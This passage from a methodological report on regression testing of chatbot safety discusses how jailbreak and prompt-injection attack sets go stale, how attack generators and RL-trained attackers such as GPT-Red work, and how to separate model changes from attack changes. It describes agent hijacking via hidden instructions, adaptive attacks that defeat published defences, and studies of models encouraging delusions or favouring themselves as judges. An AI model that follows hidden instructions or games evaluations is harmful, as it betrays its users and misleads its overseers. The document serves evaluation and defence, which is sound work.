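| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Large | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

*AIR-BENCH Live* says the largest drops were among the most compliant models, but that doesn't fit the table very well. Kimi K2 was the second safest of the twelve models on the old prompts, and looks compliant only by its new score. Mistral Large complied most on both sets, yet its score fell only about half as much as Kimi K2's.

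The new prompts are harder for most of these models, but they could be harder even if the old ones hadn't gone stale. The generation method changed completely, so the new set isn't a matched fresh set. The added categories are a smaller problem. They supply 6% of the new prompts, and even if all twelve models had complied with every one, that would explain only about 0.04 of the 0.06.

Release dates allow a rough check on whether exposure to the old prompts inflated scores. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, and AIR-BENCH 2024 appeared that July, so the model can't have trained on the published prompts. Its score still fell by 0.09 on the new prompts, which suggests that they are stronger attacks on it. If exposure had also inflated the old scores, models released later should have fallen further. Kimi K2 and the two DeepSeek models did, but Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly moved.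 Some models may well have benefited from exposure, but these results aren't enough to establish that. A better test would be to write new prompts by the 2024 method and run them alongside the published ones.

Either way, scores from the two sets aren't comparable. Kimi K2 scores better than Grok 4.3 on the old prompts but worse on the new ones.

### Keeping the attacks private

A team can slow contamination by keeping its fixed set secret. MLCommons publishes its categories of attack, its scoring rules and each model's overall result, but withholds the prompts and the judge's exact configuration. Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train against public prompts and tune their models to public judges, which raises scores without making the models more robust. Secrecy also keeps effective jailbreaks from people who would use them. The set is not fully secret if an evaluator tests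 a model through the developer's service, because the developer then receives every prompt.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the test. Because Chouldechova and colleagues could read the requests, they could show that some widely cited success rates rested on requests that weren't harmful. MLCommons tries to make up for this by keeping the prompts, replies and scores for authorised auditors and researchers. As part of this, one of its member organisations had reviewed the attack implementations by October 2026. That gives some reassurance, though a member isn't fully independent of MLCommons.

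Even when the attacks are secret, developers who see only the score can keep whichever changes improve it, and over many rounds they will fit the model to prompts they have never read. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list unlimited runs by developers among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. They propose restricting on-demand testing, which they estimate from expert judgement makes the problem 70% less likely. That restriction is awkward for regression testing, because much of the appeal of a fixed set is that a team can run it after every change.

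A compromise is to have two sets. AILuminate, the MLCommons test of plain harmful requests, divides more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official one. The museum's team could run one set every day and save another for release decisions, perhaps as an anchor set beside newly generated attacks. If scores kept improving on the daily set but not on the saved one, the team would know it was fitting the chatbot to its daily test.

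Even an attack set that is kept secret needs replacing as attackers find new methods, and results from the old and new sets are then hard to compare. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from text models by an average of 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the fall as direct evidence that models have become safer.

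## How are fresh attacks made, and how far do they move the score?

A team that replaces its 500 attack prompts every month needs each new set to be about as hard as the last. Some attack generators are likely to produce sets of similar difficulty, but others can produce a much stronger set in April than in March with the same settings.

### What a generator keeps and what it changes

The simplest generators fill in templates. For the museum's chatbot, a template might keep the story of the mislaid answer sheet and change only the person telling it, from the quiz organiser to a teacher or a caretaker. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) used templates in *SSP-Bench* to test whether models give away personal data. Their program put invented names and phone numbers into legal and medical documents and combined each document with one of six tasks. A new run changes only the invented details, so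 the attacks are unlikely to get stronger by accident.

The task makes a large difference, though. On average, the models leaked data 93.9% of the time when the task was to paraphrase the document and 14.9% when it was a database query, so a template generator's prompts stay equally hard only while the mix of templates stays the same. The generator also becomes less useful over time, much as a fixed set does, because a developer who patches the model against a template has patched it against every prompt that template can produce.

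A language model can write more varied attacks from a description of what the test should cover, as the generator in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) does. When the description names a specific behaviour to provoke, the generator keeps the harmful intent and varies the style, sentence structure and surrounding story. If it gets only a category of risk, it also varies the victims and the technical means, which comes close to inventing new goals. The museum's team could avoid that by supplying its 100 goals itself and leaving only the wording to the model.

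An *adaptive search* also needs the target chatbot. It sends an attack, reads the reply, revises the attack and tries again, so each version of the chatbot faces different attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* does some of this by rewording prompts that fail and replacing those that keep failing with new ones modelled on successful prompts. The longer such a program runs, the more successful attacks its set is likely to contain.

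Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to attack. The model tries many attacks and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that succeed. Once training stops, the attacker is as constant as any other unchanged model, but training may soon resume. OpenAI, which trains attackers this way to test its Atlas browser, sees it as an advantage that the attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models improve. This helps find weaknesses, but it complicates a comparison of March with April, because an attacker with the same name may produce stronger attacks in April.

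A team that uses human attackers can fix their instructions, time and rules, but the attackers learn between rounds. In one round of the agent-hijacking study by CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute), new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% against an unchanged model. The red teamers developed those attacks on tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office, but the attacks also worked in its three other simulated settings (travel, banking and Slack).

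*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar jumps for twelve published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. People and programs then tuned new attacks to each defence, which raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

### Choosing attacks from a pool

A team can also generate far more attacks than it needs and keep a selection. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues did this in *Jailbreak Distillation* (May 2025). They ran existing attack programs against four small "development models", pooled the resulting prompts, and kept 500, chosen mainly for how many of the development models each one worked against. Every model under test gets the same 500 prompts, so they serve as a fixed set until they go stale and the team repeats the process.

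To test their method, Zhang and colleagues ran several attack sets on ten models that had not been used to create the attacks. All the sets below use the same 200 goals from HarmBench, a public collection.

| Attack set | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 18.4% |
| Well-known role-play templates | 27.4% |
| Adversarial Reasoning (an attack program) | 48.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (an attack program) | 51.3% |
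| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (an attack program) | 52.4% |
| Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (an attack program) | 69.9% |
| Pool, random selection | 53.1% |
| Pool, best prompts for each goal | 73.3% |
| Pool, most successful prompts overall | 81.8% |

The models are the same in every row. Swapping one of the four attack programs for another could move the average by 21 points, and changing only the selection rule while keeping the same pool could move it by 29. Picking the most successful prompts overall also dropped more than a fifth of the goals from the test and made the models harder to tell apart. Under that rule, 71.1% of model pairs had clearly different scores, compared with 86.7% under random selection, because prompts that succeed against nearly every model do little to distinguish them.

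Zhang and colleagues then built a second set without reusing any prompt from the first and compared the ten models' rankings on the two sets. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both sets minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Here it was 0.822, which means that four of the 45 pairs switched order.

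That check covers only the order of the models. In a milder test, they left out one family of development models at a time, rebuilt the set, and also reported success rates for four models from the omitted families. These rates changed by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Much of the pool was probably the same in both versions, so this is weaker evidence about a wholly new set.

### The same generator, run twice

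The generator makes random choices, which a program usually derives from a starting number called the *random seed*. A different seed gives a different attack set, even if nobody changes the generator.

The effect can be very large when a search depends on early luck. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) looked for security failures using Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising points and explores from there. Across five seeds, the number of findings per run ranged from 0 to 16. One configuration averaged 4.6 findings per run, and 16 of its 23 findings came from a single seed. A team that used another seed in March and that one in April would have reported an alarming rise.

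Other generators vary less. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) tested attacks that plant documents to make a model refuse harmless questions, running each attack five times on the same questions. The success rate of one attack, which changes its text at random positions, had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 4.24 points, about twice that of the attack proposed in the paper. Two others produced the same documents in every run and had exactly the same number of successes each time. The variation therefore seems to come from regenerating the attacks and not from the models that answered. With an attack as variable as the first, two runs against an unchanged model could easily differ by six points, the same as the difference between March and April.

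Some reported variation comes mostly from small tests. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) ran each of six combinations of model and scenario three times, with a language model playing a con artist. The standard deviations ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1, which the paper attributes entirely to changes in the attacker's conversation. But the figures are consistent with a test of only ten tasks in one scenario and six in the other, where a different result on one task would move the rate by 10 or 17 points.

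Some of this variation remains even when the prompts are fixed. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 155 cases three times. The overall success rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of successes differed between runs in 14 of the 30 categories. A team that wants to know how much variation its attack generator adds needs to repeat some unchanged prompts for comparison.

### What can change without anyone deciding it

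A new random seed is the smallest difference between two generation runs. Larger ones can slip in between March and April:

- The model that writes the attacks may be a newer version. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that, against a fixed group of targets, an attacker's average success rate rises in a straight line with its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.
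- The library of attack strategies may have grown. When Zhang and colleagues added attack programs to their pool, the selected prompts became more successful.
- The attack writer may be a chatbot with safety training of its own, and after an update it may refuse more often or quietly soften the harshest requests.
- A filter may be stricter or looser. A rule that throws out clumsy prompts, for instance, probably throws out many that would have failed, and so raises the success rate.
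- The attack budget may be larger, or the generator may now see the target's replies.
- Someone may have repaired the test itself, as CAISI did when its staff fixed faults in AgentDojo's scenarios.

Freezing the attack writer solves the first of these problems, but a frozen writer becomes less effective as the target improves. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* reports that success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, and that an attacker loses its advantage once the target is more capable. A museum team that kept its 2025 attack writer for years would probably see the writer's success rate fall towards zero as the chatbot's underlying model improved. The chatbot would be better at resisting that attacker, but the decline wouldn't show how it fares against attackers who use current models.

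### Bloom: the same settings, and then a different interviewer

Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, tests models more for unwanted tendencies, such as encouraging a user's delusions, than for weakness against jailbreaks. But it generates new tests each time, and Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, measured how much the results depend on the generator.

The user first writes a configuration file, which describes the behaviour, may include example conversations, and names the models that will run the test. Bloom then works in four stages:

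1. *Understanding*: a model reads the description and examples and explains what the behaviour is, how it arises and why it matters.
2. *Ideation*: a model invents scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out, each with a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
3. *Rollout*: a model conducts the conversation with the target, playing the user and any tools, until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
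4. *Judgment*: a model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

The later stages reuse the first stage's explanation, partly so that the models running the test don't refuse to run it. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours. For each model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations, 19,200 in all, using Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage. The scenarios differed between suites, but the results generally varied little. This is encouraging for regenerated tests, because it shows that a good generator with the same configuration can produce new scenarios that give much the same rate.

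The variation won't be equally small for every target. When Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, the scenarios that almost always or almost never elicited the behaviour scored consistently, while the results of those in between could change from run to run. A suite's score will therefore be less steady for a model version with many borderline scenarios than for one with few.

Changing the model that conducts the conversation had much larger effects. Gupta and colleagues tested ordinary Claude models and copies instructed to behave oddly, such as one told to become more cheerful as the conversation went on. Opus 4.1 wrote one set of scenarios, four different models used it to conduct conversations, and Opus 4.1 judged them all. With GPT-5 conducting, the cheerful copy scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model on the ten-point scale, compared with about six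 points higher with the other three. Someone who saw only the GPT-5 results might have concluded that the two models behaved almost alike.

Test settings can change how models rank even when the models stay the same. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Claude models favour themselves when they act as judges, varying how much the testing model reasoned before it acted, the number of example conversations, and the length of the conversation. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement between the rankings was 0.38 across levels of reasoning, 0.66 across numbers of examples, and 0.63 across conversation lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased almost every time, but the order of the others shifted considerably.

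For this reason, Gupta and colleagues ask users always to cite a Bloom score together with its configuration. A score of 30% describes how a target behaved towards one interviewer, with a particular set of examples and limit on turns. A different interviewer might get 10% from the same target. If the museum's team used Bloom, they would need the same configuration in March and April, including the exact version of each model. If the configuration file gives only a general model name and the provider updates that model between the two months, the tests will differ even though the files are identical.

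### GPT-Red: one target, several attackers

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) offers an unusually direct comparison between human attackers and GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack. The scenarios came from a public competition in late 2025, in which people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. OpenAI recreated these scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. Human attackers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

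*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the same model, adds two attackers to the comparison, both GPT-5.5 without special training. The first wrote a single attack, which it could not test beforehand, and did about as well as the humans. The second could test its attacks on the target and revise them, and it did considerably better. GPT-Red did better still. Access to the target's replies therefore makes a large difference even without special training, and training adds to it.

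If a team had tested GPT-5.1 with human attacks in March and with GPT-Red in April, the reported attack success rate would have risen by 71 points even though the model hadn't changed. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never produces. GPT-Red also tended to test its attacks more often than GPT-5.5 did, but it still outperformed GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of tries.

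A team that uses a trained attacker such as GPT-Red has to record the saved version as well as the name, because versions from different points in training can differ in strength. Wallace and colleagues train attackers against defending models that improve at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defender for resisting it and finishing its original task. In a smaller experiment with this method, they saved the attacker and defender at intervals and tested them against each other. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender.

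Two attackers can also look equally strong until the targets get harder. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. If the museum's team tested a replacement for its attack generator only against an old, weak chatbot, it might wrongly conclude that the two generators were interchangeable.

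GPT-Red raises another problem for regenerated tests because OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the new model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. But Wallace and colleagues found that it failed on between 11% and just under half of the attacks in several tests kept out of training, which included strong hidden-instruction attacks and whole types of task. The tests also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the training inflated the model's score on GPT-Red's attacks. Still, a model trained against a generator may do well on every new set from that generator and remain weak elsewhere, so new wording alone doesn't make an attack set fresh.

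### Do fresh sets rank models the same way?

The safety test in SSP-Bench is the most thorough attempt covered here to make regenerated sets comparable. Deniz and colleagues start from a public database of real incidents involving AI and from existing red-teaming prompts. A language model proposes topics, writes harmful requests based on this material, and produces variants that change a request's surface form but keep its intent. Each prompt is then checked for whether it belongs in the test and whether the source material supports its label as harmful, and a judge model rates its quality.

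Three small models, the *steering panel*, answer each surviving prompt. If the prompts are too easy for the panel, the generator is instructed to write harder ones in the next round, and if they are too hard, easier ones. The version Deniz and colleagues describe had 4,656 candidates after eight rounds. A second, larger group of models answered these, and a selection program kept 1,768.

The program selects prompts that are difficult, differ from those in older tests and from each other, and, most importantly, divide the models. If a share *p* of the models responds safely to a prompt, its score for dividing them is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the models respond alike and peaks at 0.25 when half of them fail. Selecting prompts this way makes the success rate depend on which models were used for the selection, because a more capable group would split on harder prompts.

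Deniz and colleagues ran the process three times with different random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. They report a stability of 0.966 for safety, calculated as (1 + τ)/2, which corresponds to a τ of 0.93. Ignoring ties, this means that two runs put about 97% of model pairs in the same order. The runs weren't entirely independent, since each new one was designed to avoid repeating prompts from earlier runs. Even so, the prompts differed a good deal in content, which makes the agreement impressive.

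They also replaced the steering panel with three much stronger models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The new panel refused 76.8% of the prompts on average, compared with 58.6% for the old one, but the tests built with each panel ranked the other models almost identically (τ = 0.928). The second group of models, which makes the final selection, stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of changing it.

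The rankings agreed far less well with those from older, fixed tests. Between the fresh safety test and an existing leaderboard that averages nine fixed tests, τ was −0.016, so knowing a model's place on one was useless for guessing its place on the other. This looks like a dramatic case of stale prompts, but Deniz and colleagues found a different cause. Seven of the nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measure whether its output contains harmful language. The first kind agreed with the fresh test and the second kind tended to disagree, so averaging them cancelled the agreement out. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670. (Their explanation for the disagreement is that models which refuse a lot give the language classifiers little text to score. It isn't obvious why that should lead to a *bad* score.)

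A τ of 0.670 means that about one pair in six is ordered differently, whereas two fresh runs disagreed on about one in thirty. Contamination could account for some of the difference. So could saturation, because many models score within a few points of each other on the fixed tests and small changes are enough to reorder them.

The fresh prompts also revealed a larger safety gap between two sizes of Gemma 3 than the leaderboard's fixed tests did. The version with one billion parameters responded safely to 93.8% of the fresh prompts, compared with 85.5% for the version with 27 billion. That is a gap of 8.3 points, compared with only 1.1 on the fixed tests. It seems to be partly because the larger model sometimes opens with a warning and then provides the harmful content anyway. Deniz and colleagues call the gap a regression within the family. It isn't a safety regression as defined at the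 start, because it compares two sizes of the same generation rather than an old version with a new one, but it does show how a saturated test could miss one.

### A stable ranking can hide a moving score

A leaderboard is reliable if the models keep the same order when the prompts change, but a regression alarm also requires an unchanged model's score to stay about the same. In an invented example, three chatbots stay unchanged between March and April. The March attacks succeed against them 8%, 12% and 24% of the time, and the April attacks 12%, 18% and 36%. The ranking is the same, so SSP-Bench's stability measure would be a perfect 1. But all three rates have risen by half, and a team that tests only the middle chatbot would see its rate rise from 12% to 18%, exceeding a release threshold of 15%.

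The published results for SSP-Bench contain something close to a real example. Deniz and colleagues report safety rates (higher is safer) for the same models twice, in their main ranking and in a comparison of judges. Both lists use the same main judge and, according to the paper, the same test.

| Model | Main ranking | Comparison of judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 89.1% |
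| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 26.3% |

Apart from Grok 4, the seven models are in the same order in both lists, but GPT-4o is 26 points lower in the second, a change that a reader who checked only the ranking would hardly notice. Deniz and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may come from a different selection of prompts or from a mistake in one of the lists. The larger Gemma 3 model has 85.5% in one list and 13.5% in the other, which does look like a mistake.

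High agreement between rankings is also least informative about the comparison developers care about most, which is between successive versions of one chatbot. Most pairs on a leaderboard are far apart. In the fresh safety test, 83% of them differed by more than three points, and such pairs will usually keep their order even if the scores change slightly. Successive versions are more likely to be close together, like the five Qwen 3.5 models in the same test, which all scored between 98.6% and 99.1%. If three pairs in a hundred change order between runs, they are probably close pairs like these.

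There is some evidence that score levels can hold steady too. When Deniz and colleagues swapped the steering panel, the models' refusal rates changed by an average of only 0.1 points. This average might overstate the stability, because rises and falls may have cancelled out. The two versions may also have shared many prompts, since both panels had scored a common group of 1,626. A better check would be to compare each unchanged model's success rate across the three separate runs. Deniz and colleagues needed those rates to compute the rankings, but they report only how well the rankings agreed.

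## How can a test separate a change in the model from a change in the attacks?

In April the invented team changed its chatbot and its attacks at the same time, and the success rate rose from 12% to 18%. It can find out how much of the rise belongs to each change by running both versions on both months' attacks, as long as it kept the March prompts and can still run version A. Suppose the four rates come out like this:

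| | March attacks | April attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 12% | 17% |
| Version B | 13% | 18% |

This is a *crossed comparison*. The April attacks succeed five points more often than the March attacks against either version, and version B does one point worse than version A against either set. So the change in attacks accounts for five points of the six-point rise, and the change in model accounts for one. One point is five prompts in 500, which chance could easily produce, so the team has no good evidence of a regression. Version A would also have exceeded the 15% limit in Promptfoo's sample script if the team had tested it in April.

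The comparison requires two extra runs of 500 prompts. Setting it up takes little work, since Promptfoo's guide shows how to list several models as targets for one set of tests. A team that can do only one extra run should send the April prompts to version A, because that compares the two versions on current attacks.

If there is money for a third run, the team can run version A on the March prompts again. It should still score about 12%. If it doesn't, something else has changed since March, such as the judge, the sampling settings or a model that the provider updated without notice. The team has to find out what changed before interpreting the other figures.

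### When the two changes don't simply add up

Write S(A, March) for the success rate of the March attacks against version A, and so on for the other three rates. The change in the score is then the sum of three parts:

S(B, April) − S(A, March) = model change + attack change + interaction

- model change = S(B, March) − S(A, March)
- attack change = S(A, April) − S(A, March)
- interaction = [S(B, April) − S(A, April)] − [S(B, March) − S(A, March)]

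The *interaction* is how much the gap between the two versions differs from one attack set to the other. In the table above it is zero, because B is one point worse than A on both sets. The total change of 6 points is therefore 1 from the model, 5 from the attacks and 0 from the interaction.

Suppose instead that version A scores 12% on both attack sets, while version B scores 12% on the March attacks and 18% on the April ones. The score again rises from 12% to 18%, but the sum is now 6 = 0 + 0 + 6. Perhaps the April generator has started to forge messages from museum staff, which version B accepts as real and version A didn't. A team that reran only the March prompts would measure 12% for both versions and release one that fails 50% more often than the old one against current attacks.

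For a release decision, the relevant number is S(B, April) − S(A, April), the difference between the versions on current attacks, which is six points. The team doesn't have to divide those six points between the model and the attacks. An even split would assign three points to each, although neither change alone would have raised the score.

In a third case, version A scores 12% on the March attacks and 17% on the April ones, and version B scores 6% and 17%. B looks twice as safe as A on the old attacks and no safer on the new ones. The interaction is six points here too, so the team has to look at all four rates to tell this case from the previous one. Most likely, B was trained on the March prompts or close variants of them, or someone patched the chatbot against them.

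A maths test provides a well-controlled example of this pattern. Ulurmak and Kurban describe how Scale AI wrote GSM1K, a set of school maths problems that matches the public test GSM8K in style and difficulty. If the new problems had been harder, every model should have done worse on them. But some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while the scores of some Phi and Mistral models dropped much more on GSM1K.

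The team can write new prompts that use the old trick to check whether a patch blocks the whole technique or only one wording. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology behind a ranking of models by their resistance to attacks, routinely does something similar. It builds new versions of published attacks because providers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. If version B resists the March prompts but fails on new prompts that use the same trick, its improvement provides little protection.

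An interaction doesn't always mean that something odd has happened to one version, because its size depends on the scale. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a collection of hidden-instruction attacks from a competition, replays the attacks on models that the competitors hadn't attacked. They succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 20% on the older test AgentDojo. Against SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist such attacks, they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on AgentDojo. GPT-4o's rate rose more in percentage points (38 against about 30), but SecAlign's rose more as a multiple, growing more than sixfold while GPT-4o's roughly tripled.

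When two versions start from different attack success rates, some interaction in percentage points is expected. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found that success against a given target follows an S-shaped curve as the attacker gets more capable, so the same improvement in the attacker adds few points against a model that resists nearly everything and many against one that fails about half the time. An interaction is stronger evidence of a new weakness when the versions scored about the same on the old attacks, as in the second case, or when the gap changes direction.

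### A new version and a new attacker

Real evaluations often lack one of the four rates. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests. Franco used two attack methods on all three models. In one, an attacker model rewrites the request once, using persuasion techniques. In the other, a tree search, the attacker model tries several versions of the request, reads the replies and develops the promising versions. With both methods combined, the attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1.

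The rate tripled, but Franco had replaced the attacker model between the two rounds because the first was no longer the strongest available. Franco points out that the figures compare pairs of target and attacker. The comparison lacks the new attacker's rate against Fable 5.

Franco gives three reasons to think that the change of attacker can't explain the whole rise. First, the two attackers are models of similar size from the same family, Qwen. Second, a stronger attacker should raise the success rates of both methods about equally, but persuasion went from 0.42% to 7.63% and tree search only from 5.02% to 8.75%. Third, the success rate of tree search on requests about child safety fell by almost half, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause.

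The argument that a better attacker would help both methods equally is weak. Persuasion depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, since it gets one try and never sees a reply. In a tree search, an attacker that writes poorly can compensate by revising. A better attacker could therefore easily improve persuasion more than tree search. The fall on child-safety requests is better evidence that the model itself changed, though only for those requests.

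A swap between two related attackers would still be unlikely to cause an eighteenfold rise, so Fable 5.1 is probably weaker against persuasion than Fable 5, though how much weaker is unknown. Franco acknowledges that attacking Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, and for persuasion that would take only one attempt at each request.

CAISI's hijacking study has a similar gap. New attacks succeeded 81% of the time against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but CAISI reports no rate for those attacks against the model's predecessor, so its results don't show which version is safer against them. Sending the same attacks to the predecessor wouldn't have been a fair test either, because the red teamers had developed them against the upgraded model.

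### Adaptive attacks have to start afresh

The crossed comparison described so far works for prompts that nobody fitted to either version. *AI Security Leaderboard* classifies an attack as static if the method never sees the target's replies, even when a language model writes it, and as dynamic if the method queries the target repeatedly and adapts. A team can send static attacks to both versions unchanged. For dynamic attacks, it has to cross the generators instead, running both the March and April generators from scratch against version A and version B.

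The alternative is to take the attacks a generator developed against A and replay them on B. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* measures how misleading this can be. It evolved a collection of attacks against each of four Gemma generations, in three runs per generation, then replayed every collection on the other three generations.

| Target | Attacks evolved against it | Attacks replayed from other generations |
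|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

Attacks evolved against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model, and fresh attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time. If a developer had only replayed the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3, the success rate would have been at most 6.7%, and Gemma 3 would have looked far safer than its predecessor.

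Replaying the newer model's attacks on the older model exaggerates the regression. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded no more than 7.9% of the time on Gemma 2, which would put the gap in attack success rate at 26 percentage points or more. The gap was just under 15 points when each model was tested with fresh attacks.

Each generation had only three runs, so the differences between generations are uncertain. The rates for Gemma 2, for example, ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. For Gemma 3, though, even the lowest of the three fresh rates was 32.9%, so the gap between fresh and replayed attacks is much larger than the variation between runs.

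Some of that gap may arise because the search could select its own harmful requests, so the collections cover the same categories but not necessarily the same requests. A team that fixes its goals in advance might see a smaller gap. The gap also depends on the criterion for success. If any reply other than a refusal counted, the replayed attacks would have succeeded 44% to 46% of the time against Gemma 3, compared with 68.7% for fresh ones.

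The choice of cases also affects the results of *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which tested several defences against hidden instructions. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, to save money, ran on 40 that were known to be vulnerable. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore be due to easier cases.

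OpenAI attacks each new model afresh. It ran its trained attacker, GPT-Red, against every version from GPT-5.3 onwards in the same scenarios, and the success rate fell steadily to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also replayed attacks that people had written in a 2025 competition, and none of them worked on GPT-5.6. The replayed attacks can't register any further improvement, while the fresh ones still can. (The attackers differ too, so the two results don't measure the effect of replaying by itself.)

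Replaying only the attacks that worked also biases the test, because some of them presumably worked by luck. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed against the same model they had worked on before.

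So if the museum's team keeps only the attacks that succeeded against version A, it has to rerun them on A as well as on B, because their success rate on A may be well below 100% the second time.

In a fair adaptive test, the generator has the same goals and attack budget for each version of the model, and starts fresh each time. Otherwise, a generator that attacks version A first could use what it learned against version B. Human attackers can't forget what worked, and Dziemian and colleagues note that competitors could adapt strategies from one model to another. A team that uses people can have half of them start with A and the other half with B.

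The prompts will differ between the versions, so the team can't pair the results prompt by prompt, but it can pair them by goal. Suppose it has 100 goals and allows 20 attempts at each. The generator achieves 40 goals against version A and 46 against version B:

| | Achieved against B | Not achieved against B |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved against A | 36 | 4 |
| Not achieved against A | 10 | 50 |

The difference of six comes entirely from the 14 goals on which the two versions had different results. Pairing keeps variation in goal difficulty from hiding a difference between the versions, and it shows the developers where to start investigating. If most of the ten goals achieved only against B concern the staff's phone numbers, the developers know which part of the chatbot to examine.

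Zhang and colleagues object to attacking each model separately. They argue that models then face different prompts, often with unequal amounts of computing, and that small changes in the set-up can greatly alter the results. They prefer a shared set like theirs, which favours neither version and makes equal budgets easy to guarantee.

A shared attack set can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find only by probing the new version. In an early training run, GPT-Red attacked nine models, and attacks found on one often failed on the others. NIST likewise says that real attackers "tailor their techniques to particular targets and defenses". A shared set is better for detecting small differences between versions, but if attackers can try repeatedly, the release decision also needs fresh attacks, even though their results are noisier.

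### Cheaper and partial designs

Running every model version against every attack set soon becomes expensive, so a team may want to test only some of the combinations.

| Design | What it can identify | Extra cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model on new attacks | The difference between versions on current attacks | One full run, and keeping the old model available | Misses improvement on the old attacks only |
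| Private anchor set | The difference between versions on old attacks | A small run each time | Misses weaknesses that only new attacks reach |
| Frozen generator | Changes in the model, apart from run-to-run variation | Storing the attack writer and its settings | Falls behind real attackers and the target |
| Reference models | Changes in the strength of the attacks | One full run for each reference model | References may react differently from the target |
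| Changes at different times, with an overlap | The effect of each change as it happens | One extra run, and a delay | Never tests the new model on the old attacks |

An *anchor set* is a small, fixed set of attacks that the team keeps private and runs alongside the regenerated set. It takes few resources to run, but it can't separate the two cases that matter most. In the opening example, where the attacks got stronger, the rate on anchors from March would rise from about 12% to 13%. In the second case, where B has a weakness that only the April attacks reach, it would stay at 12%. The rate on the regenerated set rises from 12% to 18% in both cases. A team with only these figures could hardly tell the cases apart and might blame the attacks for a six-point regression.

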